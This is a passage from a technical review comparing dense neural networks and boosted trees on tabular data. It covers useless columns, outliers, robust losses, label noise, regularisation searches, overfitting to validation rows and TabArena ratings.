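Cherepanova and colleagues conclude that feature selection lets the dense network outperform XGBoost when the added columns are random or corrupted, but their average scores depend heavily on two tables. On ALOI, a collection of image measurements with 1,000 classes, XGBoost ran on default settings because tuning it took too long. On Higgs, a physics table, the networks scored 78% to 82% and XGBoost 72% to 73% in every set-up. This gap is so steady that it may come from a difference in how the scores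 were calculated. Without these two tables, XGBoost leads the network with Deep Lasso by 0.9 to 3.4 points in all six comparisons. The network's gain from feature selection does not depend on the two tables.

When the added columns were random, ranking columns with XGBoost or with a simple test of each column's linear relationship with the label worked about as well as Deep Lasso. Both methods could fail badly when the added columns were products of other columns. When products made up three quarters of the columns, selecting with the linear test cut accuracy on a table of forest types from 96.9% to 48.8%, and selecting with XGBoost cut accuracy on ALOI from 95.2% to 45.9%. A network trained on selected columns is therefore worth comparing with one trained on all of them.

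Selection is likely to be harder on a small table. Cherepanova and colleagues always kept the right number of columns, which nobody knows in practice, and chance correlations in 200 rows can cause errors in selection just as they do in a network. Selection must also use only the training rows. If someone picks the ten best of 1,000 random columns using all 200 rows, those columns will appear to predict the test rows because the test rows were used to choose them.

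### Whether newer networks have the same weakness

The problem comes from the fully connected first layer, not from neural networks in general. When Cherepanova and colleagues added more and more random columns, the dense network lost more accuracy than XGBoost, but the FT-Transformer was about as robust as XGBoost. Converting each column separately, as the FT-Transformer does, breaks the rotational symmetry. Grinsztajn and colleagues note that quite different ways of doing this have improved networks for tables. They suspect that breaking the symmetry accounts for much of the gain, though they did not test this separately.

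Dense networks still seem vulnerable to uninformative columns. In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), a tuned dense network averaged 85.0% on 24 classification tasks, not far behind XGBoost's 86.3%. The paper's NOISE_PAD test, which presumably adds noise columns to the table, hurt the dense network at least as much as two pretrained models. This evidence is limited because the NOISE_PAD comparison does not include trees. Some pretrained models appear to resist useless columns well. *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning* (2026) reports that the AUC of one such model, TabPFN, stayed high on artificial tables with two informative columns as added random columns raised the total from 4 to 512.

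## Outliers and noisy targets, where dense networks fall furthest behind boosted trees

Useless columns make a network's predictions slightly worse on many rows, but a single outlier can do a lot of damage. Suppose the bank wants to predict its loss on each loan, and a clerk typed 120 thousand instead of 12 thousand for one loan. If the network predicts 12 thousand for that loan, its error is recorded as 108 thousand. If it is wrong by 2 thousand on each of the other 31 loans in the batch, the mistyped loan accounts for 99% of the batch's squared error.

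Gradient descent follows the slope of the loss. For half the squared error, a row's slope equals its error, so the mistyped loan pulls on the network's output with a strength of 108. The other 31 errors point in both directions and mostly cancel, which leaves a typical combined pull of 2 × √31 ≈ 11. Other losses limit the pull of any one row:

| Loss | Pull of the mistyped loan | Typical combined pull of the other 31 |
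|---|---|---|
| Half the squared error | 108 | 11 |
| Huber loss with a threshold of 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Absolute error | 1 | 5.6 |

The Huber loss equals half the squared error up to a threshold and grows linearly beyond it. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) suggests setting the threshold at a few times the size of the noise.

The choice of loss function also changes what the network learns to predict. Suppose ten loans have identical features, and the recorded loss is 12 thousand for nine of them and 120 thousand for the tenth. Predicting the mean, 22.8 thousand, minimises squared error, while predicting the median, 12 thousand, minimises absolute error. The median is the better prediction if the 120 thousand is a typing error. If one such loan in ten really loses 120 thousand, a bank that relies on the median will set aside 120 thousand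 for every ten loans but lose 228 thousand on average.

An over-parameterised network can still memorise the erroneous 120 under any of these losses, because each one reaches zero only when the network reproduces every recorded target. A robust loss mainly slows this memorisation, which helps if training stops early.

### Extreme values in the columns

Extreme inputs affect networks much more than trees. Suppose 599 borrowers have incomes with a mean of 50 thousand and a standard deviation of 15 thousand, and a clerk mistypes the 600th borrower's income of 50 thousand as 50 million. Analysts usually subtract a column's mean and divide by its standard deviation, which here puts the mistyped income at 24.5 and leaves incomes of 20 thousand and 80 thousand only 0.03 apart. The gradient for a first-layer weight is proportional to the input value, so for the same error signal the mistyped row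 changes the income weights about 600 times as much as an ordinary row.

A tree split on income depends only on whether the value is above some threshold, such as 45 thousand. The mistyped row therefore falls on the same side as an income of 80 thousand, and rescaling the column has no effect. Trees are also safer on new rows, because a tree's prediction stays constant beyond the last threshold, whereas a ReLU network's output can keep rising or falling linearly.

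Holzmüller, Grinsztajn and Steinwart (2024), in *Better by Default*, deal with extreme inputs in two steps. Their network, RealMLP, is a dense network with improved default settings. It first subtracts each column's median and divides by the interquartile range, which is the width of the middle half of the values. It then applies

f(x) = x / √(1 + (x/3)²)

which keeps every value between −3 and 3. If the ordinary incomes follow a normal distribution, the mistyped one is about 2,470 after the first step and just under 3 after the second. An income of 80 thousand goes from 1.48 to 1.33, so ordinary values change little. When the upper and lower quartiles are equal, as in a column that is mostly zeros, RealMLP scales by the full range instead, and an outlier can squeeze the other values together again.

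Holzmüller and colleagues compared this with other ways of preparing the columns, using a simplified RealMLP on 71 classification and 47 regression tables. These are the increases in error relative to robust scaling with clipping:

| Preparation of numerical columns | Classification | Regression |
|---|---|---|
| Robust scaling without clipping | 0.5% | 9.5% |
| Mean and standard deviation, with clipping | 1.6% | 1.2% |
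| Mean and standard deviation, without clipping | 2.1% | 8.7% |
| Ranks converted to a normal distribution | 2.3% | 6.3% |

In regression, clipping mattered far more than the method of scaling. The 9.5% has a wide confidence interval, from 4.4% to 14.8%, which reflects differences between random splits of the same tables. This would be expected if most of the harm comes from a few extreme rows that sometimes land in the test set. The simplified network also does not limit its predictions, while the full RealMLP keeps regression predictions within the range of the training targets.

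The comparison probably makes the chosen method look better than it is, because Holzmüller and colleagues developed RealMLP on the same tables. The smallest table has 1,847 rows, and they say it is unclear how well the settings carry over to very small tables. Still, clipping is easy to try because it needs no labels and no tuning.

### Estimating the noise in each row

Typing errors are rare, but most targets contain some noise, and often more in some rows than in others. Kartashev, Rubachev and Babenko (2025), in *Unveiling the Role of Data Uncertainty in Tabular Deep Learning*, examined how a model's performance depends on the noise in each row. They assume that

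y = f(x) + e^g(x) × ε

where f(x) is the part of the target that the columns determine, e^g(x) is the standard deviation of the noise for a row with columns x, and ε is a standard normal random number.

They train a CatBoost model to predict f and g together by maximum likelihood. Apart from a constant, this means minimising the sum over all training rows of

g(x) + (y − f(x))² / (2e^2g(x))

A higher noise estimate lowers the second term but raises the first. For a group of similar rows, the best value of e^(2g(x)) is their average squared error. If predictions typically miss by 2 thousand for loans to shopkeepers and 20 thousand for loans to farmers, the model should learn noise levels close to 2 thousand and 20 thousand.

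CatBoost's noise estimates were close to the true noise on a simulated table and correlated strongly with a dense network's estimates on three real tables. Kartashev and colleagues then sorted the test rows by estimated noise and compared the squared errors of a dense network and XGBoost. On several tables, the dense network did much worse than XGBoost on the noisiest rows. The effect was clearest on a house-price table and a map-route table. It was subtler on a weather table, but the gap still grew faster than the squared error.

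Noise in the test targets can't explain this. For any model,

expected squared error = noise variance + (prediction − f(x))²

and the first term is the same for both models. The network's predictions must therefore have been further from f(x) on these rows, probably because the training rows most like them had noisy targets too.

The noise estimates include everything that CatBoost can't predict, even real patterns that it misses. Kartashev and colleagues got the same results when they repeated their comparisons between network designs using two kinds of dense network to estimate the noise, but they don't report this check for the comparison with XGBoost. One table, of cooking times, did not fit the pattern, and they suspect that the noise estimates failed there. The method would be harder to use on 600 rows, where a flexible model can fit the training targets so closely that the noise is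 underestimated.

### Three designs that help on noisy rows

Kartashev and colleagues found that three newer network designs outperformed a plain dense network mostly on noisy rows. Better use of similar rows could explain this, because averaging the targets of m similar rows divides the noise variance by m. If the noise has a standard deviation of 10, averaging 25 rows reduces its variance from 100 to 4. If the standard deviation is 0.5, the noise variance of a single row is only 0.25, so averaging more rows gains little.

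The first design, numerical embeddings, turns each value into a list of numbers before the main network combines the columns. One version, PLR, passes the value through periodic functions, such as sines and cosines of different frequencies, then through a linear layer and a ReLU. Two similar incomes can then get quite different lists if the target changes sharply between them.

Kartashev and colleagues attribute the benefit of embeddings to placing rows with similar targets closer together. They used the output of the network's first block to find the training rows nearest each test row, then measured how much their targets differed from the test row's. The differences were smaller with embeddings. They argue that noisy rows gain the most because their predictions depend more heavily on neighbouring rows. On a table of delivery times, embeddings made predictions worse overall but still slightly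 better on the noisiest rows.

They also tried to improve the neighbours directly. Before the main training, they took one row and two others at random, and trained the embeddings to place the first closer to whichever of the two had the more similar target. The average improvement over a plain dense network rose from 2.0% to 2.8%, with large differences between tables. On a small table, this step could make predictions worse, because a flexible embedding could learn to arrange the rows by their recorded targets, including the noise.

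ModernNCA, the second design, uses a dense network to find training rows that resemble the new one, then predicts by combining their targets. Because it averages over many neighbours, it fits the noise less closely. Its error on noisy training rows was much higher than the dense network's, which is direct evidence that it memorised less. But on two tables, it did worse than the dense network on rows with low or medium noise, where the averaging blurred real differences.

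The third, TabM, trains many versions of a dense network together. These branches share most of their weights, and TabM averages their predictions. To see how this affects noise, Kartashev and colleagues split the gradient of the squared error for one row into two parts:

gradient = 2(φ(x) − f(x))∇φ(x) − 2e^g(x)ε∇φ(x)

Here φ(x) is the network's prediction and ∇φ(x) lists how much the prediction changes with each weight. The first part moves the prediction towards the true value, and the second moves it towards the noise in the recorded target.

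The shared weights receive the average of the branches' gradients. On artificial data, where the clean and noisy parts of the gradient can be calculated, averaging shrank the noisy part more, so the clean part was larger relative to the noise than in a single dense network. This advantage grew with the noise until the noise became so strong that TabM failed too. An ordinary ensemble averages its networks' predictions only after training, when each network may already have fitted the same noise. This may be why Lounici and colleagues gained little from averaging ten plain networks.

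This explanation is incomplete because every branch sees the same recorded target for a given row, so the branches' noise is not independent. If all the branches made the same prediction, averaging would shrink the clean and noisy parts by the same factor. The difference must come from disagreement among the branches, but Kartashev and colleagues do not explain why this preserves the clean part.

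### A saw-toothed boundary and 50 pixel values

The gradient measurements used an artificial table whose two columns give each row's position in a rectangle 1 unit wide and 10 high. A line with five saw teeth runs up the rectangle, and the true target is 1 to the left of the line and 0 to the right. At height h, the added noise has a standard deviation of h⁶/62,500, which is 0.25 halfway up and 16 at the top. An appendix gives the formula as h⁶/4, which is equivalent if h is first divided by 5.

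The plain network reproduced the teeth near the bottom, but its predictions became smoother further up until the teeth disappeared. An ensemble of five such networks did almost the same. Embeddings and TabM gave much better predictions where the noise was strong. ModernNCA recovered the overall shape well even there, but it blurred the sharp edges where there was little noise.

The plain network failed here by smoothing too much, not by reproducing the noise. It was trained with dropout and early stopping, which limit memorisation but may also have kept it from learning the teeth. Poor performance on noisy rows therefore does not necessarily mean that a network has memorised them.

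The result also depends on the size of the table, which had 80,000 training rows. About 16,000 of them lie at the height of the top tooth, half on each side of the line. The average targets on the two sides should differ by 1, with a standard error of about 0.15 from the noise. With 600 training rows, only about 120 would lie at that height, and the standard error would be about 1.8, which is too large for any method to find the tooth reliably.

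Kartashev and colleagues created uncertainty in another way by deleting information from CIFAR-10. Each image has 3,072 pixel values, and they kept the same random 50 for every image, so that many images no longer contained enough information to identify their class:

| Model | Accuracy with all pixel values | Accuracy with 50 pixel values |
|---|---|---|
| Dense network | 58.3% | 47.5% |
| Dense network with embeddings | 57.2% | 48.7% |
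| ModernNCA | 57.5% | 48.5% |
| Ensemble of dense networks | 60.9% | 49.4% |
| TabM | 61.0% | 50.5% |

With complete images, the plain network beat embeddings and ModernNCA, and TabM did no better than an ordinary ensemble. When only 50 pixel values were kept, all three designs had an advantage of about one percentage point. The experiment supports the link between this advantage and uncertainty, but deleting pixels also cuts the number of columns by 98%, which could favour some designs for reasons unrelated to uncertainty.

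CIFAR-10 was the only classification test. The row-by-row analysis covers only regression, and Kartashev and colleagues deliberately left out general remedies such as dropout and weight decay. Most of the evidence comes from tables with thousands of rows or far more, so it is uncertain how much these designs would help on tables with a few hundred rows.

### Noisy rows overfit first

Early stopping normally chooses one epoch for the whole table. In *Revisiting Tabular Deep Regression*, a follow-up from the same group, Rudenko, Bulgakov and colleagues (2026) show why this can be a poor compromise. They trained a dense network on 20,000 simulated rows with varying amounts of noise and tested it on targets without noise. The network began to overfit the noisy regions while still improving on the less noisy ones. When they gave every row the same amount of noise, this pattern disappeared.

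They then tested the idea on the seven largest tables of their benchmark. They saved the network at every epoch, divided the validation rows into five groups by estimated noise, and chose the best epoch for each group. They predicted each test row using the network saved at the epoch chosen for its group.

The median reduction in RMSE was only 0.18%. The method clearly won on three of the seven tables and tied on the other four. RMSE fell much more on two tables, by about 5% for shop sales and about 2.4% for building-permit times. Random groups of the same size brought no benefit.

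The method would be impractical for the bank because dividing 120 validation loans into five groups would leave 24 in each, too few to choose an epoch reliably. Even on the large tables, using ten groups instead of five reduced the median gain to 0.11%.

### Robust losses on tables

Rudenko and colleagues also compared 18 regression losses on 41 tables, tuning a dense network separately for each loss and table. Most losses, including absolute error and the Huber loss, did not consistently beat squared error. Squared error had a lower RMSE than either on a table of energy use in 5G networks (4.07, against 4.17 for absolute error and 4.15 for Huber), but Huber did better than squared error on a table of Californian house prices (0.267 against 0.274).

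The use of RMSE to measure error partly explains why robust losses did not do better. RMSE is lowest when a model predicts the mean, so it favours training on squared error over a loss minimised by the median. It also gives extreme test targets great weight, whether or not they are genuine. A robust loss could still help when the extreme training targets are recording errors and the test targets are clean.

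Quantile loss did better. The network predicts many quantiles of the target, such as the value that the target has a 90% chance of falling below, and the final prediction is their average. For the quantile at level τ, the loss is

τ × (y − q) if the target y is above the predicted quantile q

(1 − τ) × (q − y) if it is below

For the 90% quantile, the loss for predicting too low is nine times the loss for predicting too high by the same amount. The slope of the loss never exceeds 1, however extreme the target, so one row has limited influence on each quantile. The average of evenly spaced quantiles approximates the mean, which is the prediction that minimises RMSE. These two properties may explain why quantile loss did better than absolute error.

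Quantile loss lowered the dense network's median RMSE by only 0.55% compared with squared error, with 21 clear wins, 15 ties and 5 losses. Changing the optimiser from AdamW to Muon, a newer method, lowered it by 1.5% with the same loss function.

Rudenko and colleagues then tried to delay overfitting on noisy rows with a loss function called AdaQR. It replaces each recorded target with a bell curve centred on it, and the network learns the curve's width for each row. A wide curve makes the exact recorded value less important. On 28 tables with at least 1,000 training rows, AdaQR lowered the dense network's median RMSE by 0.66% compared with squared error, and quantile loss lowered it by 0.47%. Neither loss function helped reliably on the 13 smaller tables, where the published totals imply that AdaQR had three wins, seven ties and three losses, and quantile loss had five wins, five ties and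 three losses.

Robust losses look better in tests on contaminated data. *Alternate loss functions and regression models that achieve robustness to outliers* (2026) proposes two smooth approximations to absolute error and reports better results than with the Huber loss on five benchmarks contaminated with outliers. Some losses, such as the logarithmic loss listed in *DL101 Neural Network Outputs and Loss Functions* (2025), go further and reduce a row's influence as its error grows. A row with a large enough error can then have almost no effect on training, whether it contains a typing mistake or is correct but rare.

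### Boosted trees and wrong labels

Boosted trees resist extreme inputs, but they can memorise extreme targets and wrong labels too. A row with a wrong target continues to attract corrections from each new tree. For half the squared error, XGBoost sets the value of a leaf, the group of rows at the end of a branch, to

leaf value = sum of the rows' remaining errors / (number of rows + λ)

where λ is a penalty, and adds only a fraction of this value to the predictions.

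Suppose λ is 1, the fraction is 0.3, and the mistyped loan, with an error of 108 thousand, shares a leaf with 19 loans that the model predicts correctly. The new tree raises the prediction for all 20 by 0.3 × 108/21 ≈ 1.5 thousand. If the mistyped loan is alone in its leaf, its prediction rises by 0.3 × 108/2 ≈ 16 thousand, and ten such trees remove about 80% of its error. The model then memorises the typing error quickly, but this harms predictions only for new loans that fall into the same small leaves.

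Eisenbürger, Otten and colleagues (2024), in *Training Gradient Boosted Decision Trees on Tabular Data Containing Label Noise*, followed this process in classification. They corrupted 10% of the training labels in a table of 13,611 dry beans and trained XGBoost for 100 rounds, adding trees in each. At first the model predicted the true class for most of the mislabelled beans, but it gradually learned the wrong labels.

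When the mislabelled examples in each class were all given the label of one other class, boosted trees came to predict the wrong label as often as the true one after about 60 rounds. When the wrong labels were spread over all classes, this took about 95 rounds. With 30% of labels corrupted, accuracy on clean test labels fell as training continued. Boosted trees therefore benefit from early stopping for the same reason as dense networks.

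A different loss can also weaken the effect of wrong labels. In classification, boosted trees normally minimise the cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability that the model assigns to the recorded label. Luo, Quan and Xu (2023), in *Robust-GBDT*, point out that this loss has no upper limit, which makes it sensitive to wrong labels. They build on an alternative that does have a limit:

loss = (1 − p^q)/q

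where q is between 0 and 1. A row's pull on the model's output is 1 − p under cross-entropy and p^q × (1 − p) under this loss. If the model gives a recorded default a probability of only 5%, setting q to 0.5 reduces the loan's pull from 0.95 to 0.21. At a probability of 95%, the pull hardly changes. Their full loss also multiplies this expression by (1 − p)^r, which gives less weight to rows that the model already predicts well and helps when one class is rare.

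XGBoost also uses the second derivative of the loss, which can be negative for some rows under the new loss. Luo and colleagues show that training still works if the second derivative is positive for rows where p is at least 0.5. Negative values can act as regularisation because they lower the sum of the second derivatives in a leaf, and XGBoost stops splitting a leaf when that sum is too small.

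They tested the loss in XGBoost and in LightGBM, another boosted-tree program, on 25 tables with 297 to 581,012 rows. They corrupted between 0% and 40% of the training labels and ranked eight methods, with 1 as the best rank:

| Method | Average rank, 15 two-class tables | Average rank, 10 multi-class tables |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost with the robust loss | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| LightGBM with the robust loss | 2.0 | 2.3 |
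| XGBoost | 3.4 | 4.0 |
| LightGBM | 3.7 | 4.9 |
| Random forest | 5.8 | 4.7 |

The multi-class averages here come from the ranks for the individual tables. Luo and colleagues report lower averages, apparently because they divided the totals for ten tables by 15.

The robust versions also did better on the two-class tables when no labels had been corrupted. In most of these tables, one class was much more common than the other, so part of the robust versions' advantage may come from the adjustment for rare classes. Ranks don't show how large the gains were. Neither this comparison nor the one by Eisenbürger and colleagues included a dense network, so the evidence that noise harms dense networks more than boosted trees comes mainly from regression.

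Removing or relabelling suspicious rows gave mixed results. Eisenbürger and colleagues tried both, using four methods to find wrong labels during training. With 30% of the labels corrupted, the best combination raised accuracy from 90.4% to 93.0% on a table of 569 breast-cancer patients. But on Covertype, a table of 581,012 patches of forest, every combination lowered accuracy, from 76.9% to between 72.6% and 74.6%.

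The gain on the small table is weak evidence, because each experiment was run only once and the improvement may be only three more correct predictions, if the test set had 114 patients, as the accuracies suggest. The loss on Covertype is easier to explain, because about 40% of the rows that one method marked as mislabelled had correct labels. In a separate test on the bean table, the best results usually came from treating fewer rows than there were wrong labels.

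## Searching for the right mix of regularisers for each table

A robust loss or a penalty on each weight is a single defence against memorisation, but several defences can be combined. In *Well-tuned Simple Nets Excel on Tabular Datasets*, Kadra, Hutter and colleagues (2021) used an automated search to choose the best combination from 13 regularisers for each table. They concluded that a plain dense network regularised this way predicts better than boosted trees.

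Their network always had nine layers of 512 units. With the bank's 15 columns as input, it would have about 2.1 million parameters, or nearly 5,900 for each of the 360 training loans in a 60/20/20 split into training, validation and test rows. They used 40 classification tables with 452 to 416,188 rows, 18 of which had 10,000 rows or fewer.

Nineteen settings controlled which regularisers were on and how strong they were. A search program scored each combination it tried on the validation rows and used the scores to choose the next one. It stopped after four days or 760 combinations per table, whichever came first. Kadra and colleagues then retrained the best network on the training and validation rows together. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies in each class, so guessing between two classes scores 50%.

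### What the regularisers do to memorisation

Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. Gradients from many rows restore the weights that encode a shared pattern, but when weights memorise a single row, only that row's gradient restores them.

Data augmentation trains the network on altered rows. Mix-up blends two rows and their labels. For example, an equal blend of a repaid loan with an income of 60 thousand and a default with an income of 20 thousand is a loan with an income of 40 thousand that counts as half a default. The 360 training loans form 64,620 pairs, so the network rarely sees the same example twice, and a narrow spike in its predictions around one mislabelled loan conflicts with the blends near it. Cut-mix takes some columns from one row and the rest from another, while cut-out hides some columns, which makes it harder to recognise a loan by one unusual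 value. Adversarial training shifts each row slightly in the direction that most increases its loss, but keeps its label, so the network has to either ignore a wrong label or be wrong over a larger area around it.

Two regularisers, dropout and snapshot ensembles, work by averaging. For a snapshot ensemble, the learning rate falls and jumps back up several times during training, and the final prediction averages the predictions of the networks saved just before each jump. Kadra and colleagues trained for 105 epochs, in three such cycles of 15, 30 and 60 epochs.

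Structural regularisers change the network's layout. Skip connections carry a layer's input around that layer. Shake-Shake and Shake-Drop also randomly perturb parallel branches, which makes it harder for them to jointly memorise a particular row.

The last three regularisers affect memorisation indirectly. Batch normalisation makes a row's outputs depend on which other rows are in its batch. Stochastic weight averaging averages the weights from different points in training. Lookahead takes five to ten ordinary steps, then keeps only part of the resulting change in the weights.

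### Early stopping and the order of learning

Early stopping was not one of the 13, and every network trained for the full 105 epochs. It works because gradient descent learns patterns that many rows share before those that only one row has. For a linear model or an infinitely wide network, trained on half the squared error, each independent pattern in the table is learned at its own speed:

share of the pattern fitted after t steps = 1 − (1 − ηλ)ᵗ

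Here η is the step size and λ is the strength of the pattern in the training rows. Suppose 100 loans have identical columns, and another loan has a wrong label that the network can fit only through features unique to that loan. If all rows have length 1, λ is 100 for the group and 1 for the single loan. With η = 0.005:

| Steps | Group pattern fitted | Single loan's label fitted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.5% |
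| 10 | 99.9% | 4.9% |
| 100 | 100% | 39% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 99.3% |

When training stops after ten steps, the network has learned almost all it can from the group and has barely begun to fit the wrong label. Baygorrea and Gomes's dense network also learned the true digits several epochs before the wrong labels.

Like weight decay, early stopping makes a network fit rare but correct rows less closely. It also doesn't protect against a spurious column. Hundreds of patients share the misleading hospital pattern, so a network learns it early in training.

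### What the search achieved

Kadra and colleagues compared their regularised network with other models on the test rows:

| Compared with | Wins | Losses | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same network without regularisation | 35 | 5 | 0 |
| Same network with tuned dropout only | 30 | 8 | 2 |
| XGBoost | 26 | 12 | 2 |
| TabNet | 38 | 2 | 0 |
| NODE | 19 | 2 | 0 |
| AutoGluon, restricted to networks | 30 | 9 | 1 |

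TabNet and NODE are networks designed for tables, and AutoGluon is a program that trains and combines many models automatically. NODE ran on its default settings and exceeded the memory or time limit on 19 tables. All the differences are statistically significant.

On the 18 small tables, regularisation raised the plain network's balanced accuracy by a mean of 3.3 percentage points and a median of 1.6. The largest gain, from 38.0% to 61.5%, was on a table of heart arrhythmias with 452 patients and about 280 columns. This table has about as many columns as training rows, so a dense network can easily fit chance patterns in it.

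No regulariser was part of the best mix for every table, and many mixes included at least one from each family. Kadra and colleagues also tested each regulariser alone, with its strength tuned where it had one. Averaging their published scores over the 18 small tables gives these changes from the plain network:

| Regulariser | Change in balanced accuracy, in points |
|---|---|
| Best mix for each table | +3.3 |
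| Shake-Drop | +1.9 |
| Skip connections | +1.6 |
| Mix-up | +1.6 |
| Cut-mix | +1.1 |
| Shake-Shake | +0.9 |
| Cut-out | +0.6 |
| Snapshot ensembles | +0.6 |
| Batch normalisation | +0.6 |
| Dropout | +0.6 |
| Adversarial training | +0.5 |
| Lookahead | 0.0 |
| Weight decay | 0.0 |
| Stochastic weight averaging | −4.6 |

Much of the structural regularisers' gain comes from the arrhythmia table. Without that table, mix-up comes first with a gain of 1.4 points. Weight decay alone gave no gain on average, although it is one of the most common remedies. The poor result for weight averaging may come from a fault in the runs, since it scored 2.6% on a large two-class table where guessing would score 50%.

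The evidence that every table needs its own mix is weaker. Kadra and colleagues also tried switching on the five most frequently chosen regularisers for every table and tuning only their strengths. Mixes chosen for each table beat this fixed set on 23 tables, lost on 15 and tied on two. On the small tables, their average lead was only 0.2 points. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from using several regularisers together, so someone without time for a four-day search could use a fixed set and probably lose little accuracy.

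### How strong is the win over XGBoost?

The regularised network's lead over XGBoost came mostly from large tables, where it won 18 times and lost four. By the published scores, it won on eight of the small tables, lost on seven and tied on three. Its wins were larger than its losses, so it still led by 2.4 points on average.

Class weights may explain part of that lead. The networks' loss function gave rare classes extra weight, which helps balanced accuracy, but the paper does not mention class weights for XGBoost. On four tables where the largest class made up 76% to 88% of the rows, even the unregularised network beat XGBoost by 3 to 6 points. The small tables show a similar pattern:

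| Small tables | Wins over XGBoost | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten with classes of roughly equal size | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Eight with unequal classes | 6 | 0 | 2 |

If XGBoost had no class weights, the comparison with XGBoost gives little evidence about which model handles memorisation better on small tables. The comparison with the plain network doesn't have this problem, because both networks used the same loss.

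Kadra and colleagues used only one split per table. Much of the noise averages out over 40 tables, but individual results can be unreliable. On a table of 898 steel samples, XGBoost scored 85.4% without early stopping and 90.0% with it, while the network scored 89.3%. The rarest class in that table has about eight rows, so its accuracy can depend on one or two test rows.

The search used 20 processor cores for up to four days per table, or up to 1,920 core-hours, and XGBoost had the same budget. Most of the search was unnecessary, since the network was already ahead of XGBoost on 25 tables and behind on 13 after half an hour. After four days it was ahead on 30 and behind on nine, though its lead shrank when both models were retrained with the validation rows included.

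### When the search overfits the validation rows

A long search can also overfit the validation rows. The arrhythmia table has about 90 of them. If a network's true accuracy is 85%, its score on 90 rows has a standard error of √(0.85 × 0.15/90), or 3.8 percentage points.

Suppose the search tries 760 combinations that all have a true accuracy of 85%. If their mistakes were independent, the best would score about 95% on the validation rows by luck. In practice, different networks tend to get the same rows wrong. If four fifths of the variance in their scores is common to all of them, each score still has independent noise of 1.7 points, and the best combination looks about 5 points better than it is.

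The search can still be useful. If the true accuracies of the combinations vary with a standard deviation of 1 point, the combination with the best validation score will have a true accuracy about 1.6 points above average, although its validation score will be about 6 points above average. The combination with the highest true accuracy would be 3.2 points above average.

The outcome of the search can be unstable. When Kadra and colleagues also let the search choose the learning rate, balanced accuracy on a table of 1,000 German loans fell from 74.6% to 64.9%. Over all 40 tables, the extra setting made no significant difference, with 21 wins and 18 losses.

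Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) found that trying more combinations can lower accuracy in practice, although it never lowers the expected accuracy in the calculation above. On *TabArena*, their benchmark of 51 tables, they tried a default and 200 random settings for most models. They also combined settings into ensembles, choosing the members by validation score. The test performance of ModernNCA, the network that predicts from similar training rows, peaked with 25 settings and then declined, while its validation score kept improving. With all the settings, it ranked first on the validation data but sixth on the test data.

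Networks overfitted the validation data much more than other models did. An ensemble of ModernNCA networks with ten settings overfitted more than any tree model with 201. The exception was TabM, which trains many branches together. Erickson and colleagues suggest that TabM benefits from averaging its branches, stopping them all at the same time and having a moderate number of settings to search. When they combined all kinds of model into one ensemble, the selection procedure gave too much weight to ModernNCA and RealMLP, whose validation scores were inflated, and too little to TabM. The ensemble still beat every individual model.

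These problems occurred even though Erickson and colleagues used eight-fold cross-validation on the rows outside the test set. On the arrhythmia table, eight-fold cross-validation would provide about 360 validation rows instead of 90 and cut the standard error from 3.8 to 1.9 points. It requires training eight networks for each combination of regularisers, which is feasible on a table this small.

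### A penalty designed for tables, and fixed defaults

Another way to limit the search is to use a regulariser designed for tables. *TANGOS* (Jeffares, Liu and colleagues, 2023) encourages different hidden units to respond to different columns. It measures each unit's response to a column using gradient attributions, which are how much the unit's output changes when the column's value changes slightly.

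Suppose a network's input columns are income, debt and age. Two units with attributions of (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) each respond to a single, different column. Two units with attributions of (0.7, 0.7, 0) and (0.7, 0.6, 0.4) each use several columns and largely duplicate one another, with a cosine similarity of about 0.91. Training with TANGOS favours the first pair. Weight decay penalises only the sizes of the weights, so it doesn't distinguish between the pairs in this way.

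Favouring units that use few columns should make it harder for a single unit to memorise a loan, since it usually takes several columns to tell one loan apart from the rest. It should also weaken the rotational symmetry that makes dense networks vulnerable to useless columns. Jeffares and colleagues report that their method helps networks predict new rows. However, it requires a lot of computation, since a layer of 512 units has 130,816 pairs to compare. They list more efficient versions as future work.

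Holzmüller and colleagues avoid searching on each new table by giving RealMLP, their improved dense network, fixed defaults that they chose on 118 tables and tested on 90 others. Choosing settings on many tables makes the choice much less noisy, because an error of 3.8 points on one table shrinks to about 0.35 points when averaged over 118 similar tables. But the defaults can't adapt to an unusual table, and they may not suit one as small as the bank's.

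RealMLP with these defaults was competitive with boosted trees in the tests by Holzmüller and colleagues. Combining it with boosted trees that also used improved defaults gave excellent results without tuning.

### Dense networks and boosted trees on TabArena

TabArena provides a broader comparison. For tables with fewer than 2,500 rows, Erickson and colleagues averaged the results over 30 splits, compared with the single split that Kadra and colleagues used. They rated the models by Elo, a system borrowed from chess in which

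expected win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^(−lead/400))

A lead of 100 points means winning on about 64% of tables, and a random forest with default settings has a rating of 1000. These are the ratings from the 2025 paper for all 51 tables:

| Model | Default settings | Best setting found | Ensemble of settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealMLP | 1238 | 1342 | 1564 |
| TabM | 1343 | 1447 | 1541 |
| Ordinary dense network | 1065 | 1220 | 1327 |
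| LightGBM | 1197 | 1446 | 1527 |
| CatBoost | 1427 | 1469 | 1482 |
| XGBoost | 1225 | 1404 | 1440 |

With default settings, RealMLP was about as good as XGBoost but well behind CatBoost, which it would be expected to beat on only a quarter of tables. Choosing the best of 201 settings raised RealMLP's rating by 104 points. Combining models with different settings into an ensemble raised it by another 222 points and put it first. An ensemble averages out errors and doesn't depend on one setting chosen using noisy validation scores.

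Even as an ensemble, the ordinary dense network performed worse than all three boosted-tree programs, so the success of RealMLP and TabM doesn't extend to every dense network. The leading networks and boosted trees did not differ significantly.

More recent ratings are available separately for small tables. Codesota's *Tabular Machine Learning*, a page on a third-party website, reproduces the TabArena leaderboard as it stood on 10 June 2026. Leaving aside pretrained networks, which rank higher, these are the ratings for ensembles of settings:

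| Model | All 51 tables | 36 small tables |
|---|---|---|
| RealMLP | 1513 | 1483 |
| TabM | 1447 | not listed |
| LightGBM | 1433 | 1389 |
| CatBoost | 1417 | 1362 |
| XGBoost | 1375 | 1324 |

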